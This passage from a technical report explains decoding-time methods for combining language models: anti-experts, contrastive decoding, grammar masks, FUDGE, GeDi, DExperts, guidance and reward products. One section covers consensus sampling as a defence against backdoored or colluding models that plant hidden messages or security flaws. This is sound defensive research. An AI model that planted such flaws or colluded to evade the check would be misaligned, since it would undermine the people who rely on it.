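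Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, show how this happens with conditions that seem compatible. They trained image models on scenes containing a single object, then combined the condition "object at this location" for several locations. The Bayesian formula usually failed to produce the requested objects, and some images contained no object at all. No training scene had two objects, so the models had never seen an example of "an object here and an object there". Dividing by a model of empty scenes, rather than by the model of all the training scenes, made the combination work for several objects, though results got worse as more objects were added. Each ratio then represents only the addition of one object.

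Products can still generate combinations missing from the training data if the experts are broad enough. Hinton fitted 15 experts to clusters of points on a grid, and most learned a long, narrow strip. Each cluster lay where two strips crossed. The fitted model also generated points at one crossing where the data had none, because both strips included that area.

A single overconfident expert can wrongly veto a text by giving it a score near zero. Suppose three experts each score text A ten times as high as text B, and a fourth wrongly scores A at one ten-thousandth of B. The first three together make A 1,000 times as likely as B, but the fourth makes B ten times as likely as A. One remedy is to mix a graded expert with a small constant, so that its score never falls below, say, 0.01. If the fourth expert's scores were 0.0001 for A and 1 for B, this floor would make A about ten times as likely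 as B. Hinton's grid experts had such a floor, since each was a mixture of a bell curve and a uniform distribution. A floor also weakens correct vetoes, so it suits uncertain classifiers better than rules that must hold.

### AND NOT

Let c be an attribute to avoid, such as "toxic". Since a text either has the attribute or lacks it, the distribution of texts without it is

p(x | not c) ∝ p(x) · (1 − p(c | x))

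A common shortcut uses p(c | x) as an anti-expert, giving p(x) / p(c | x)^λ, where λ is the strength. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022) derives its rule for "c₂ but not c₁" this way, dividing by the probability under c₁ and adding an adjustable weight. Both formulas lower the probability of texts that clearly have the attribute, but their effects on other texts differ greatly.

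| p(c given x) | Exact factor, 1 − p | Anti-expert factor, 1/p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.000001 | nearly 1 | 1,000,000 |

The exact factor never exceeds one and treats all clearly harmless texts almost equally, whereas the reciprocal has no upper limit. The reciprocal multiplies the base model's probability by 10,000 times as much for a text with a one-in-a-million chance of being toxic as for one with a one-in-a-hundred chance, even though both are fine. It also barely distinguishes toxicity probabilities of 0.9 and 0.99, for which the exact factor differs tenfold.

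Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, point out that the reciprocal version may not have a finite Z, whereas the exact version always has one. In a one-dimensional test, guidance based on the exact factor reproduced the target distribution, while guidance with a constant negative strength failed completely, though they note that the failure may be less severe in high dimensions. On two sets of small images, their method removed an unwanted class more reliably than the alternatives and better preserved the balance among the remaining classes.

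The exact factor needs an accurate classifier, though. Diffusion models apply it through a weight of p/(1 − p). *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) criticises this weight as extremely sensitive when p is close to 1. It is 99 at p = 0.99 and 999 at p = 0.999, so a classifier error of less than 0.01 can change it tenfold. Multiplying the probabilities of complete texts is less sensitive to such errors, because a text with either value of p keeps almost none of its probability. The error then matters only if nearly everything the base model writes has the unwanted attribute.

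Using reciprocals for NOT also gives the wrong result for OR. "a or b" is equivalent to "not (not a and not b)". With the exact factor for NOT, 1 − p, this gives p(a) + p(b) − p(a)p(b), the correct probability for independent attributes. With reciprocals, it gives 1 / [(1/p(a)) · (1/p(b))] = p(a)p(b), which is the formula for AND. Gaudi and colleagues arrive at the same expression.

Alesiani, Warrell and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models*, compared constant weights with weights calculated from the attributes' probabilities. On coloured digits, constant weights satisfied a simple NOT in 99.5% of images and calculated weights in 96.5%, against 90.0% without guidance. A crude anti-expert can therefore be very good at keeping an attribute out, but this score doesn't measure its distortion of everything else. For an OR of mutually exclusive attributes,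 constant weights succeeded in 77.0% of images and calculated weights in 98.0%. For random formulas with five AND or OR operators, the figures were 75.2% and 94.4%.

When the anti-expert is a language model, the tiny denominators belong to strange tokens. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) divides a large model's next-token probabilities by those of a small model, because small models are more prone to repetition and drifting off topic. In one of the paper's examples, "1961" was a good next token and "NetMessage" made no sense. The large model gave "NetMessage" a probability of only 3 × 10⁻⁹, but the small model gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, so its ratio was about 37,500, far above that of "1961".

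The ratio of the two models' probabilities can also penalise correct tokens. After the fragment "unic", both models gave the ending of "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so its ratio was close to one and worse endings scored higher. In *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) proved that contrastive decoding linearly extrapolates from the two models' logits towards those of a hypothetical, much larger model. They attribute the loss of obvious answers to this extrapolation.

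Li and colleagues fixed both problems by allowing only tokens that are at least a tenth as likely as the top token under the large model. This rule excludes "NetMessage", and when the large model gives nearly all the probability to one token, only that token remains. The method combines a soft AND NOT with a hard AND. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a later version that multiplies base^(1+β) by anti-expert^(−β) and still includes a cutoff of this kind.

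### Consensus sampling

A product always yields some text unless Z is zero, even when the experts barely overlap. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method that works on complete outputs and can decline to answer instead. It is meant for harms that nobody can detect by reading the output, such as a secret message hidden in an image or a security flaw deliberately planted in a long program. The user has k models and believes that at least s of them are safe, but doesn't know which.

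1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, give no answer.

With three models and s = 2, suppose the models assign an ordinary output probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The two lowest average 0.015 and all three average 0.02, so the acceptance probability is 0.015/0.02, or 75%. If a malicious model assigns its own output a probability of 0.5 and the other two each assign it one in a million, the acceptance probability is about 6 in a million.

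The accepted outputs follow the distribution

q(y) = (1/Z) · (average of the s lowest probabilities of y)

With s = 1 this is the minimum rule, the strict end of the generalised-mean family. Kalai and colleagues liken this case to CP-Δ, an earlier method for keeping models from reproducing copyrighted material. With s = k the method accepts everything and becomes an ordinary mixture. When s is between 1 and k, the method is a threshold vote rather than a full AND, because an output remains possible as long as fewer than s models give it zero probability. With s = 2 and three models, for example, at least two must allow it.

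For any set of unsafe outputs, the guarantee is

probability of an unsafe output ≤ R · (average risk of the s safest models)

In each round, the probability of returning a particular output is the average of its s lowest probabilities, because the chance of drawing it cancels the denominator in step 3. That average is no higher than the average over the s safest models. Summing over the unsafe outputs and over at most R rounds proves the bound. If the two safest models each produce a flaw in one of every million programs, twenty rounds keep the risk to at most 1 in 50,000, however the third model behaves. The bound holds without a definition of "unsafe", but if all the models share a fault, the output will have it too. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors, which an attacker would have to plant in more than k − s models, than against jailbreak prompts that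 succeed on many models at once.

The probability of getting no answer after R rounds is (1 − Z)^R, so adding rounds reduces refusals, but it also weakens the safety bound. With s = 1, the two film-review models have a Z of about 0.10, so ten rounds would end without an answer about a third of the time. To limit refusals, most of the models must be safe and the safe ones must overlap. Overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives. With three models, two safe and overlapping by 0.2, the chance of no answer is at most 0.9^R, or 12% after twenty rounds.

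The method's main practical weakness is that it needs the sources to overlap. Overlap can shrink exponentially as texts get longer, and Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found little of it even between models trained in the same way. They see better prospects for short, constrained answers such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas. In their own image test, one of three sources produced images that contained a hidden fictitious credit card number. The other two sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly. The method returned none of the images with the hidden number across 30 prompts. It gave no answer for 37% of the prompts with one round, but answered all of them with four.

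*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that the method refuses too often and that colluding models can exploit it by giving good outputs very low probabilities, which makes those outputs less likely to be accepted. The paper's alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, always returns an output. After R rejections, it considers the rejected drafts that came closest to acceptance and returns the one with the largest sum of its k − s highest probabilities.

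In simulations, the new method returned an output from a safe model in 83% of runs, compared with 20% for the original method. Under collusion, the figures were 68% and 1%. These figures count refusals against the original method, which refused in 72% of runs, or 83% under collusion. Because it refused so often, the original method returned an output from an unsafe model in only about 8% of runs, compared with 17% for the new method. Under collusion, those figures were about 16% and 32%. The new method's advantage is clearer among the runs that produced an answer under collusion, where only about 9% of the original method's outputs came from safe models.

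Always answering also weakens the guarantee, because it adds a term to the bound equal to (1 − Z)^R times the probability that the fallback output is unsafe. The paper treats this term as negligible for large R, which is true only if Z is not tiny. With a Z of one in a million and 1,000 rounds, the method would use the fallback 99.9% of the time, and the bound would provide almost no guarantee of safety.

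## How is a rule or an attribute turned into an expert?

A rule like "valid JSON" or an attribute like "polite" describes a finished text, but a decoder needs a score for every possible next token of an unfinished one. That score can come from an automaton, a classifier, a pair of small language models, or the base model itself under a different prompt.

### A rule as a mask

A formal rule gives every finished text a score of 1 or 0. For the next token of an unfinished text, this becomes

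p(next token) ∝ base(next token) · m(next token)

where m is 1 if the text, with that token added, still has some continuation that obeys the rule, and 0 if it has none. Setting probabilities to zero in this way is called masking.

To work out m, a program first converts the rule into an automaton, which consists of a finite set of states and a table giving the next state for each state and character. The automaton changes state as it reads the text, and the text obeys the rule if the automaton finishes in an accepting state. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls a state live if some path leads from it to an accepting state, and a token valid if it leads to a live state. The decoder therefore only has to remember the current state, however long the text is.

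Suppose the output must be a JSON object with one key, "ok", whose value is true or false. A regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns, expresses this as `\{"ok":(true|false)\}`, where the bar means "or" and the backslashes mark the braces as ordinary characters. Suppose also that the vocabulary has only eight tokens: `{"`, `ok`, `":`, `true`, `false`, `"yes"`, `}` and the end token. The rule has six states when compiled for this vocabulary.

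| State | Text so far | Valid next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | `{"` |
| 1 | `{"` | `ok` |
| 2 | `{"ok` | `":` |
| 3 | `{"ok":` | `true`, `false` |
| 4 | `{"ok":true` or `{"ok":false` | `}` |
| 5 | the complete object | end |

*Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) describes masking as a cycle of three steps.

1. The decoder looks up the mask for state 3, which is 1 for `true` and `false` and 0 for the other six tokens.
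2. It applies the mask to the base model's probabilities. If these are 0.5 for `"yes"`, 0.3 for `true`, 0.1 for `false` and 0.1 for the remaining tokens together, only 0.3 and 0.1 survive, and rescaling turns them into 0.75 and 0.25. In practice, programs set the logits of invalid tokens to minus infinity, and softmax does the rest.
3. It draws a token, say `true`, and moves the automaton to state 4, where only `}` is valid.

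The rule decides which tokens are possible, and the base model still decides between them.

Tokens complicate this because they rarely line up with the units of a formal language. The token `":` closes a string and adds a colon, which a JSON parser treats as two symbols. Restricting the model to tokens that match the parser's symbols can lower the quality of the output, so the mask should also accept tokens that cross symbol boundaries. Koo and colleagues handle this with a second automaton that translates sequences of tokens into characters. Combining it with the rule's automaton produces one that reads tokens directly. The translating automaton depends only on the vocabulary, so the same one works for every rule, and the rule's automaton works with every model.

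Masking needs no training, and its speed depends on how much work the program does in advance. The simplest method tests the whole vocabulary at every step, which is 50,257 tokens for GPT-2. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, instead build an index beforehand that lists the valid tokens for each state, so finding them takes constant time on average. Their example applies a rule for decimal numbers to a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". Only "A" is invalid at the start. Once the model has written ".2", the index also excludes "." and ".2", because a number can have only one decimal point. Koo and colleagues report compiling rules about 7,000 times faster than this earlier approach.

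A finite automaton can't track brackets nested to arbitrary depth, which full JSON and most programming languages allow. These languages need a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack that records the open brackets. Whether a token is valid can then depend on the entire stack, and there are infinitely many possible stacks, so a program can't list every case in advance. *XGrammar* (2024) precomputes the answer for tokens whose validity doesn't depend on the entire stack and checks the others during decoding, while the language model computes its logits. Its automaton reads bytes rather than characters because some tokens contain only part of a character.

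A model that can call outside programs, or tools, may have hundreds available, each with its own request format, and the selection can change with every user. Compiling all the formats in advance would delay the first token. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write freely until it produces a tag that names a tool, then applies that tool's grammar until the request is complete. It compiles parts of a grammar only when the text reaches them, and reuses parts that different grammars share.

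On a collection of about 11,000 JSON formats, XGrammar-2 took 5.4 milliseconds to prepare and 0.13 milliseconds per token. Without its optimisations, preparation took almost five seconds. In tests of tool calling with models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, generation was at most 6% slower than unconstrained generation. SGLang and vLLM, two open-source programs for running language models, include the engine.

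Masks can enforce more than syntax. For example, Koo and colleagues include a rule that makes the model copy a passage from a given text, which prevents it from inventing a quotation. But a mask works only if a program can tell from an unfinished text whether the rule can still hold. A program that counts syllables can do this for the metre of a poem, but no program can do it for formality or topic, because almost any opening could still lead to a formal text.

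### Classifiers that look ahead

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, replace the 0 or 1 with a probability. If a is the desired attribute, Bayes' rule for a single token gives

p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, a) ∝ base(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) · P(a | x₁ … xᵢ)

The last factor is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, given the text up to and including the candidate token. This probability is the look-ahead value of the unfinished text, meaning the average score of the base model's completions if texts with the attribute score 1 and all others score 0. A mask depends only on whether this value is zero.

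Suppose a formal email so far reads "Do you".

| Next word | Base model | Chance of a formal text | Multiplied | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| want | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| prefer | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| wanna | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Want" is not informal in itself, but in this example the base model tends to continue it informally, so the classifier marks it down.

To train the classifier, Yang and Klein take complete texts with known labels and cut each one off after every token. They label every fragment of a formal text "will be formal", even if it shows no sign of formality yet. In their test on rhyming couplets, the second line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, the model could have written "clear" immediately, but it wrote "pretty" first, so "clear" fell on the tenth syllable. A classifier that judged only the words already written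 would not have favored "pretty".

The look-ahead value concerns the base model's completions, so the best training texts are ones the base model wrote. For the couplets, Yang and Klein sampled 10 million texts from the base model. A classifier trained on people's writing estimates how those people would have continued, which may differ from how the base model would continue.

The classifier must run separately for each candidate token, because each token produces a different text. FUDGE limits the computation by using a small classifier and testing only the base model's 200 most likely tokens. To combine several attributes, the decoder adds the logarithms of the classifiers' outputs, which relies on the independence assumption discussed earlier. FUDGE generated the couplets with three classifiers, for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence. Unlike a mask, the method can't guarantee an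 attribute, because the classifiers' outputs are only estimates.

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoid a separate run for every candidate by building the classifier from a language model. They train one small model on labelled texts, each preceded by a code for its class, such as "positive" or "negative". The model can then say how likely a text is under either code, and Bayes' rule turns the two answers into a classification:

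P(c | x₁ … xₜ) = P(c) · p(x₁ … xₜ | c) / [P(c) · p(x₁ … xₜ | c) + P(c̄) · p(x₁ … xₜ | c̄)]

where c is the desired code and c̄ the opposite one. A language model gives the probabilities of all next tokens in a single run, so two runs, one per code, are enough to classify every candidate in the vocabulary. An ordinary classifier would need tens of thousands. Because each label belongs to a whole training text, the result is again an estimate of how the finished text will turn out, though for texts like those in the training set.

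The division also removes what both classes have in common. Suppose the small model was trained on film reviews, and the text so far is equally likely under both codes. If "great" has a probability of 0.02 under the positive code and 0.005 under the negative one, its classification score is 0.8. "Cinematic" might have a probability of 0.01 under both, so it scores a neutral 0.5. Generating text directly from the small model with the positive code would produce many film-review words, and Krause and colleagues found that their small model tended to turn other prompts into reviews. When the small model is used as an expert, it influences the sentiment, while the base model determines the subject.

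GeDi departs from Bayes' rule in three ways. First, it raises the classification score to a power greater than one. Second, it averages the evidence over the length of the text, because a product over many tokens quickly becomes extreme. If each of 100 tokens is 1.1 times as likely under the positive code, the odds are almost 14,000 to 1 in favour of "positive", and no single further token can change the classification. After averaging, the odds are 1.1 to 1. Third, it discards the tokens with the lowest classification scores, but keeps enough tokens to retain a minimum share of the probability and keeps every token whose score is high enough.

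Training the small model takes less than a day on one graphics processor. The training minimises a weighted sum of two losses, one for predicting text and one for classifying it, because language models trained only to predict text tend to classify it less well. When a 345-million-parameter model steered the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, each token took 0.095 seconds, compared with 0.060 for GPT-2 XL alone. An earlier method, PPLM, which repeatedly adjusts the base model's internal values towards the attribute, took 3.1 seconds per token.

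### A pair of small language models

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, skip the classification and put the language models straight into the product. They fine-tune one small model on wanted text, as the expert, and another on unwanted text, as the anti-expert. At each step, the new distribution is

softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

where z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert. The equivalent product is

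p(x) ∝ P(x) · [P⁺(x) / P⁻(x)]^α

This has the same form as the later rule with q and p at the start of the report. To reduce toxic language, Liu and colleagues trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. It matters that both models learned from comments, because otherwise the ratio would also steer the base model towards or away from the style of online comments. They set α to 2 for toxicity. For sentiment, they trained one pair of models on about 4,000 film reviews each and used that pair in both directions, with α set to 3.2 to make text positive and −3.2 to make it negative.

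Before combining the logits, DExperts removes the base model's unlikely tokens. It keeps either a fixed number of top tokens or the smallest set whose total probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, and sets all other logits to minus infinity. This step comes first because a nonsense token can have a very large ratio of expert to anti-expert probability if the anti-expert gives it almost no probability, as happened with "NetMessage" in contrastive decoding. The expert and anti-expert cannot restore a token that has already been removed.

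GeDi and DExperts both compare wanted with unwanted text, but they differ in how the text so far affects the steering. Suppose one token is four times as likely in wanted text as in unwanted text, and another is equally likely in both. DExperts at α = 1 always favours the first by a factor of four. GeDi uses Bayes' rule, so without its added strength and length averaging, the factor depends on the odds that the text so far belongs to the wanted class. It is 3.9 at odds of 1 to 100, 1.6 at even odds, and only 1.01 at 100 to 1. GeDi therefore has little effect once the text clearly belongs to the wanted class, whereas DExperts continues to steer just as strongly. That may be desirable if a single toxic word counts as a failure, but it also alters texts that needed no correction.

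If no examples of good text are available, the base model can serve as the expert. Setting z⁺ = z gives softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻), which scales up the base model's logits and subtracts a multiple of the anti-expert's. Liu and colleagues found this less effective than using a separate expert with the anti-expert, probably because the base model and the anti-expert differ in more than toxicity.

The pair can also represent the effect of training. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) uses a small fine-tuned model as the expert and the same model before fine-tuning as the anti-expert. The ratio of their probabilities captures what fine-tuning changed, and multiplying a larger base model's probabilities by this ratio transfers the change without modifying the larger model's parameters.

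By a common estimate, a model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations per token. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* estimates that adding two small models of n parameters each raises this to 2(N + 2n). With a 27-billion-parameter base model and two 4-billion-parameter models, a combination used in its experiments, the total is 70 billion operations instead of 54 billion, or about 30% more. When the aim is to suppress particular content, models that only count three-word sequences can replace the small networks and add almost no computation. The paper also tests a version that completely bans the few tokens that the anti-expert favours most strongly over the expert.

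Small models can fail in ways unrelated to the attribute. In one financial task, the large model wrote a numbered list of shares. If the small models predict a ticker symbol or a bullet after "1.", the difference between their predictions there is mostly noise. If only one of them follows the large model's format, the preference for that format no longer cancels out, and the difference steers the format too.

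### The same model under another prompt

A prompt can define an attribute without any training data. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, run the base model twice, once with the prompt c and once without it, and combine the results:

log p̂(w) = log p(w) + γ · [log p(w | c) − log p(w)] + constant

Here w is the next token, and all probabilities are conditioned on the text so far. The formula multiplies the base model's probability p(w) by [p(w | c)/p(w)]^γ. By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the brackets is proportional to p(c | w), the probability a classifier would supply, so the model acts as its own classifier. With γ = 0 the prompt c has no effect, and γ = 1 is ordinary prompting. Values above 1 amplify the prompt's effect.

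Suppose an assistant is told to answer enthusiastically, and this raises the probability of starting with "Oh" instead of "The" from 0.1 to 0.4. With γ = 1.5, the probability of "Oh" becomes 0.62, and with γ = 3 it becomes 0.96. Words that the instruction doesn't affect keep the same ratios to one another at every γ, because the bracketed term adds the same amount to each.

The method came from image generation, where the model needs training to work without a prompt. Language models already continue texts of any length, so leaving out the prompt is enough. Sanchez and colleagues started the version without a prompt from the prompt's last token in their standard tests. The user can also supply a negative prompt c̄ instead of leaving the prompt out. The formula then starts from log p(w | c̄) and moves towards log p(w | c), so the user can specify in words both what to strengthen and what to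 avoid.

A closely related method, contrastive decoding, removes implausible tokens and then divides a large model's probabilities by those of a small model, which Li and colleagues call the amateur. The amateur is usually the smallest model in the same family, but the large model with most of the prompt hidden, for example all but the last token, can be used instead. The division then favors words that depend on the prompt, as classifier-free guidance does.

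Classifier-free guidance keeps more of the original distribution than contrastive decoding does. It can be written as p(w | c) · [p(w | c)/p(w)]^(γ−1), so a token's ordinary probability still counts. Contrastive decoding ranks tokens by the ratio alone, which is the ranking that guidance approaches as γ grows without limit, and it therefore needs a cutoff. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds a similar cutoff to classifier-free guidance. The resulting method no longer matches the derivation from Bayes' rule, but it excludes tokens to which the prompted model gives low probability. Contrastive decoding also searches for a high-scoring text instead of sampling one, keeping the five best partial texts at each step.

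Running the same model twice nearly doubles the computation. Contrastive decoding with a 125-million-parameter amateur model adds only about 1% to the computation of a 13-billion-parameter model, but the amateur can only supply a general contrast between weaker and stronger writing. A prompt can describe almost any attribute, as long as the base model understands the description.

### Access, vocabularies and running costs

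All these methods need access to the base model's next-token scores. Open-source software makes this easy. Ji, Khamis and colleagues (2026) note in *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* that Transformers and vLLM both let users insert a function, called a logits processor, that changes the scores before the program picks a token. Commercial services may give less access. When Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3, OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, so DExperts could only rerank those 100.

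Experts that score tokens must also use the base model's vocabulary. Otherwise, one model may be choosing between " world" and " word" while the other has already produced " wor" and is choosing between "ld" and "d". Converting the text between vocabularies at every step doesn't solve this. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo2-1B the text "Hello wor", which its vocabulary splits into "Hello" and " wor". The model assigned "ld" a probability of only 0.0005, compared with 0.03 for " world" after "Hello" alone, because its training texts always contained " world" as a single token.

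ByteSampler converts each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, a unit that all models share. It lists the token sequences that begin with the text so far and that the model's tokeniser could produce, including those whose last token runs past the end of the text. It then adds up the probabilities of the sequences that continue with the same byte. For "Hello wor", the sequence "Hello", " world" adds its probability to the byte "l". The list stays short because only the last few bytes are ambiguous.

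ByteSampler requires no training and barely changes the model's predictions. OLMo2-1B's uncertainty about English text was 0.87 bits per character with ByteSampler and 0.85 with ordinary tokens. But English tokens in the test data averaged 4.5 characters, so generating one byte at a time takes several times as many steps. Hayase and colleagues used ByteSampler to steer Llama 3.1 with a DExperts-style pair of OLMo2 models, which have a different vocabulary. Chan and colleagues also combined different models through bytes, which was slow, as reported earlier.

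Retraining avoids the slowdown. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) trains a copy of a model to reproduce the original's behaviour with another vocabulary. Its experiments moved several models to the Qwen vocabulary, and these could then be combined with Qwen models one token at a time. Each model has to be retrained once, and the copy may not match the original perfectly. An expert from the base model's own family is often the simplest choice.

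The table summarises the four constructions. Every neural expert also needs memory for its own parameters and its record of the text.

| Construction | Factor on the next token | What must be trained | Extra work per token | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 1 if a valid continuation remains, otherwise 0 | Nothing; a program compiles the rule | A lookup, plus some checks for nested grammars | Any, but the rule must be compiled for it |
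| Classifier | Probability that the finished text will have the attribute | FUDGE: a classifier of unfinished texts. GeDi: a small language model with class codes | FUDGE: up to 200 runs of a small classifier. GeDi: two runs of a small language model | Shared |
| Pair of small models | (expert / anti-expert)^α | Two small language models, on wanted and unwanted text | One run of each small model | Shared, or converted to bytes |
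| Same model, other prompt | (with prompt / without prompt)^γ, applied to the version without | Nothing | One more run of the base model | Shared automatically |

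## How is a preference or a reward turned into an expert?

To turn preferences into a score, developers ask people to choose between pairs of answers and train a reward model on their choices. The model takes a prompt and a complete answer and returns a number r, which should be higher for the answers people chose. Because r can be negative and a factor in a product cannot, the expert is exp(r/β), where β is a positive number that sets how much the reward counts. A more fundamental reason for using the exponential is that standard preference training aims at exactly the distribution that multiplies a language model by this expert.

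### The product behind preference training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts a language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. If reward were the only goal, the ideal model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, however strange. Training therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model it started from. For a given prompt, the aim is to find the distribution π over complete answers that maximises

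E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖ref)

where E[r(y)] is the average reward of answers drawn from π. The solution is

π*(y) = (1/Z) · ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logarithms of the solution gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of r turns the objective into

β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

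The optimum is a product of two factors, the reference model and the expert exp(r), whose strength is 1/β. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it. A pass-or-fail rule is the extreme case in which passing texts get a reward of 0 and failing texts get minus infinity.

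Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and answer B a probability of 0.1, and A has a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, A's factor is exp(0), or 1, and B's is exp(2), or about 7.4. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.9 and 0.74, which rescale to 0.55 and 0.45.

| β | Strength 1/β | A | B | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model alone | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
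| 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

At β = 0.5, the model still assigns a higher probability to A, the answer with the lower reward. B becomes more likely than A only when exp(1/β) exceeds nine, the ratio of A's probability to B's under the reference model. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, but doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward.

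### A trained model as an expert

Rearranging the same formula gives exp(r/β) = π*(y)/ref(y), up to a constant, so the expert can be computed from the trained model and its reference model without the reward model. This is convenient for decoding because a trained language model supplies next-token probabilities, whereas a reward model scores complete answers, so using it directly requires an estimate of the look-ahead value at every token. The ratio also provides an expert from models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

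Now suppose that several models started from the same reference model, each trained on its own reward rᵢ, and that a user wants the weighted sum w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … instead. The exponentials multiply, so the optimum for the combined reward is the product that *PoEM* approximates token by token:

π(y) ∝ ref(y) · [π₁(y)/ref(y)]^w₁ · [π₂(y)/ref(y)]^w₂ · …

Collecting the powers of the reference model gives

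π(y) ∝ ref(y)^(1 − w₁ − w₂ − …) · π₁(y)^w₁ · π₂(y)^w₂ · …

In the next example, one model was trained to be correct and another to be brief, both with β = 0.5. Each reward is 1 if the answer has the desired property and 0 otherwise.

| Answer | Reference | Trained for correctness | Trained for brevity | Weights 1 and 1 | Weights ½ and ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, wrong | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
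| Long, right | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Short, right | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

When both weights are one, the reference model's exponent is −1, which corrects for the background the two trained models share. Without this correction, "long, right" would come first with 0.42. When the weights sum to one, the reference model drops out of the formula, leaving the weighted geometric mean of the trained models.

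The identity assumes that all the models share a reference model, that they were trained using the KL penalty with the same β, and that training reached its optimum. If the values βᵢ differ but are known, using the exponent wᵢβᵢ/β corrects for the difference. A finite network trained for a limited time only approaches the optimum.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that no method can reliably combine the trained models unless they were trained with a suitable penalty, such as the KL penalty. In their example, the first reward's top answer scores 1 on that reward and −1 on the second, and the second reward's top answer does the opposite. Of two other answers, one scores ½ on both rewards and the other scores 0 on both. The ½ answer is the best compromise, but without a penalty each model puts all its probability on its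 own top answer, so the models' probabilities don't show which of the other two is better. With the KL penalty, every answer that the reference model can produce keeps some probability, and that probability reflects the answer's reward.

Shi and colleagues also bound the loss from imperfect training. If every answer's log probability is within L of its optimal value under each model, and no model's KL divergence from the reference exceeds C, the combined objective falls short of its optimum by at most 2 · exp(C) · L. The bound is loose for long answers because errors in log probability add up over tokens, so an error of 0.01 per token makes L equal to 1 for a hundred-token answer.

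### Changing the penalty after training

Nobody knows the best β in advance, and the usual way to find it is to train several models. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, train only one. A special case of the formula above, with a single trained model and a weight λ, gives the optimum for a penalty of β/λ:

π(y) ∝ ref(y)^(1−λ) · π_trained(y)^λ

At each token, the decoder adds λ times the trained model's logits to (1 − λ) times the reference model's. In the two-answer example, a model trained at β = 0.5 gives the answers probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. Setting λ to 0.5 reproduces the row for β = 1, and setting it to 2 reproduces the one for β = 0.25.

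Liu, Guo and colleagues checked the method, DeRa, against models retrained at each penalty. In a toy task that rewarded summaries for having the right length, the two approaches produced similar rewards and length distributions. They then trained a model with β = 0.1 to summarise Reddit posts and varied λ from 0.5 to 10. Google's PaLM 2 judged pairs of summaries for 1,000 posts. DeRa outperformed the original model at some values of λ above 1, and retraining at the corresponding penalties confirmed the improvement.

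Very high values of λ damaged the text. When asked how to make a fake credit card, a seven-billion-parameter chat model gave instructions at λ = 0, a warning at λ = 1, and a partly garbled warning at λ = 10. In another test, a model had to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding anything. Setting λ = 2 reduced invented content, but at λ = 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and added stray symbols.

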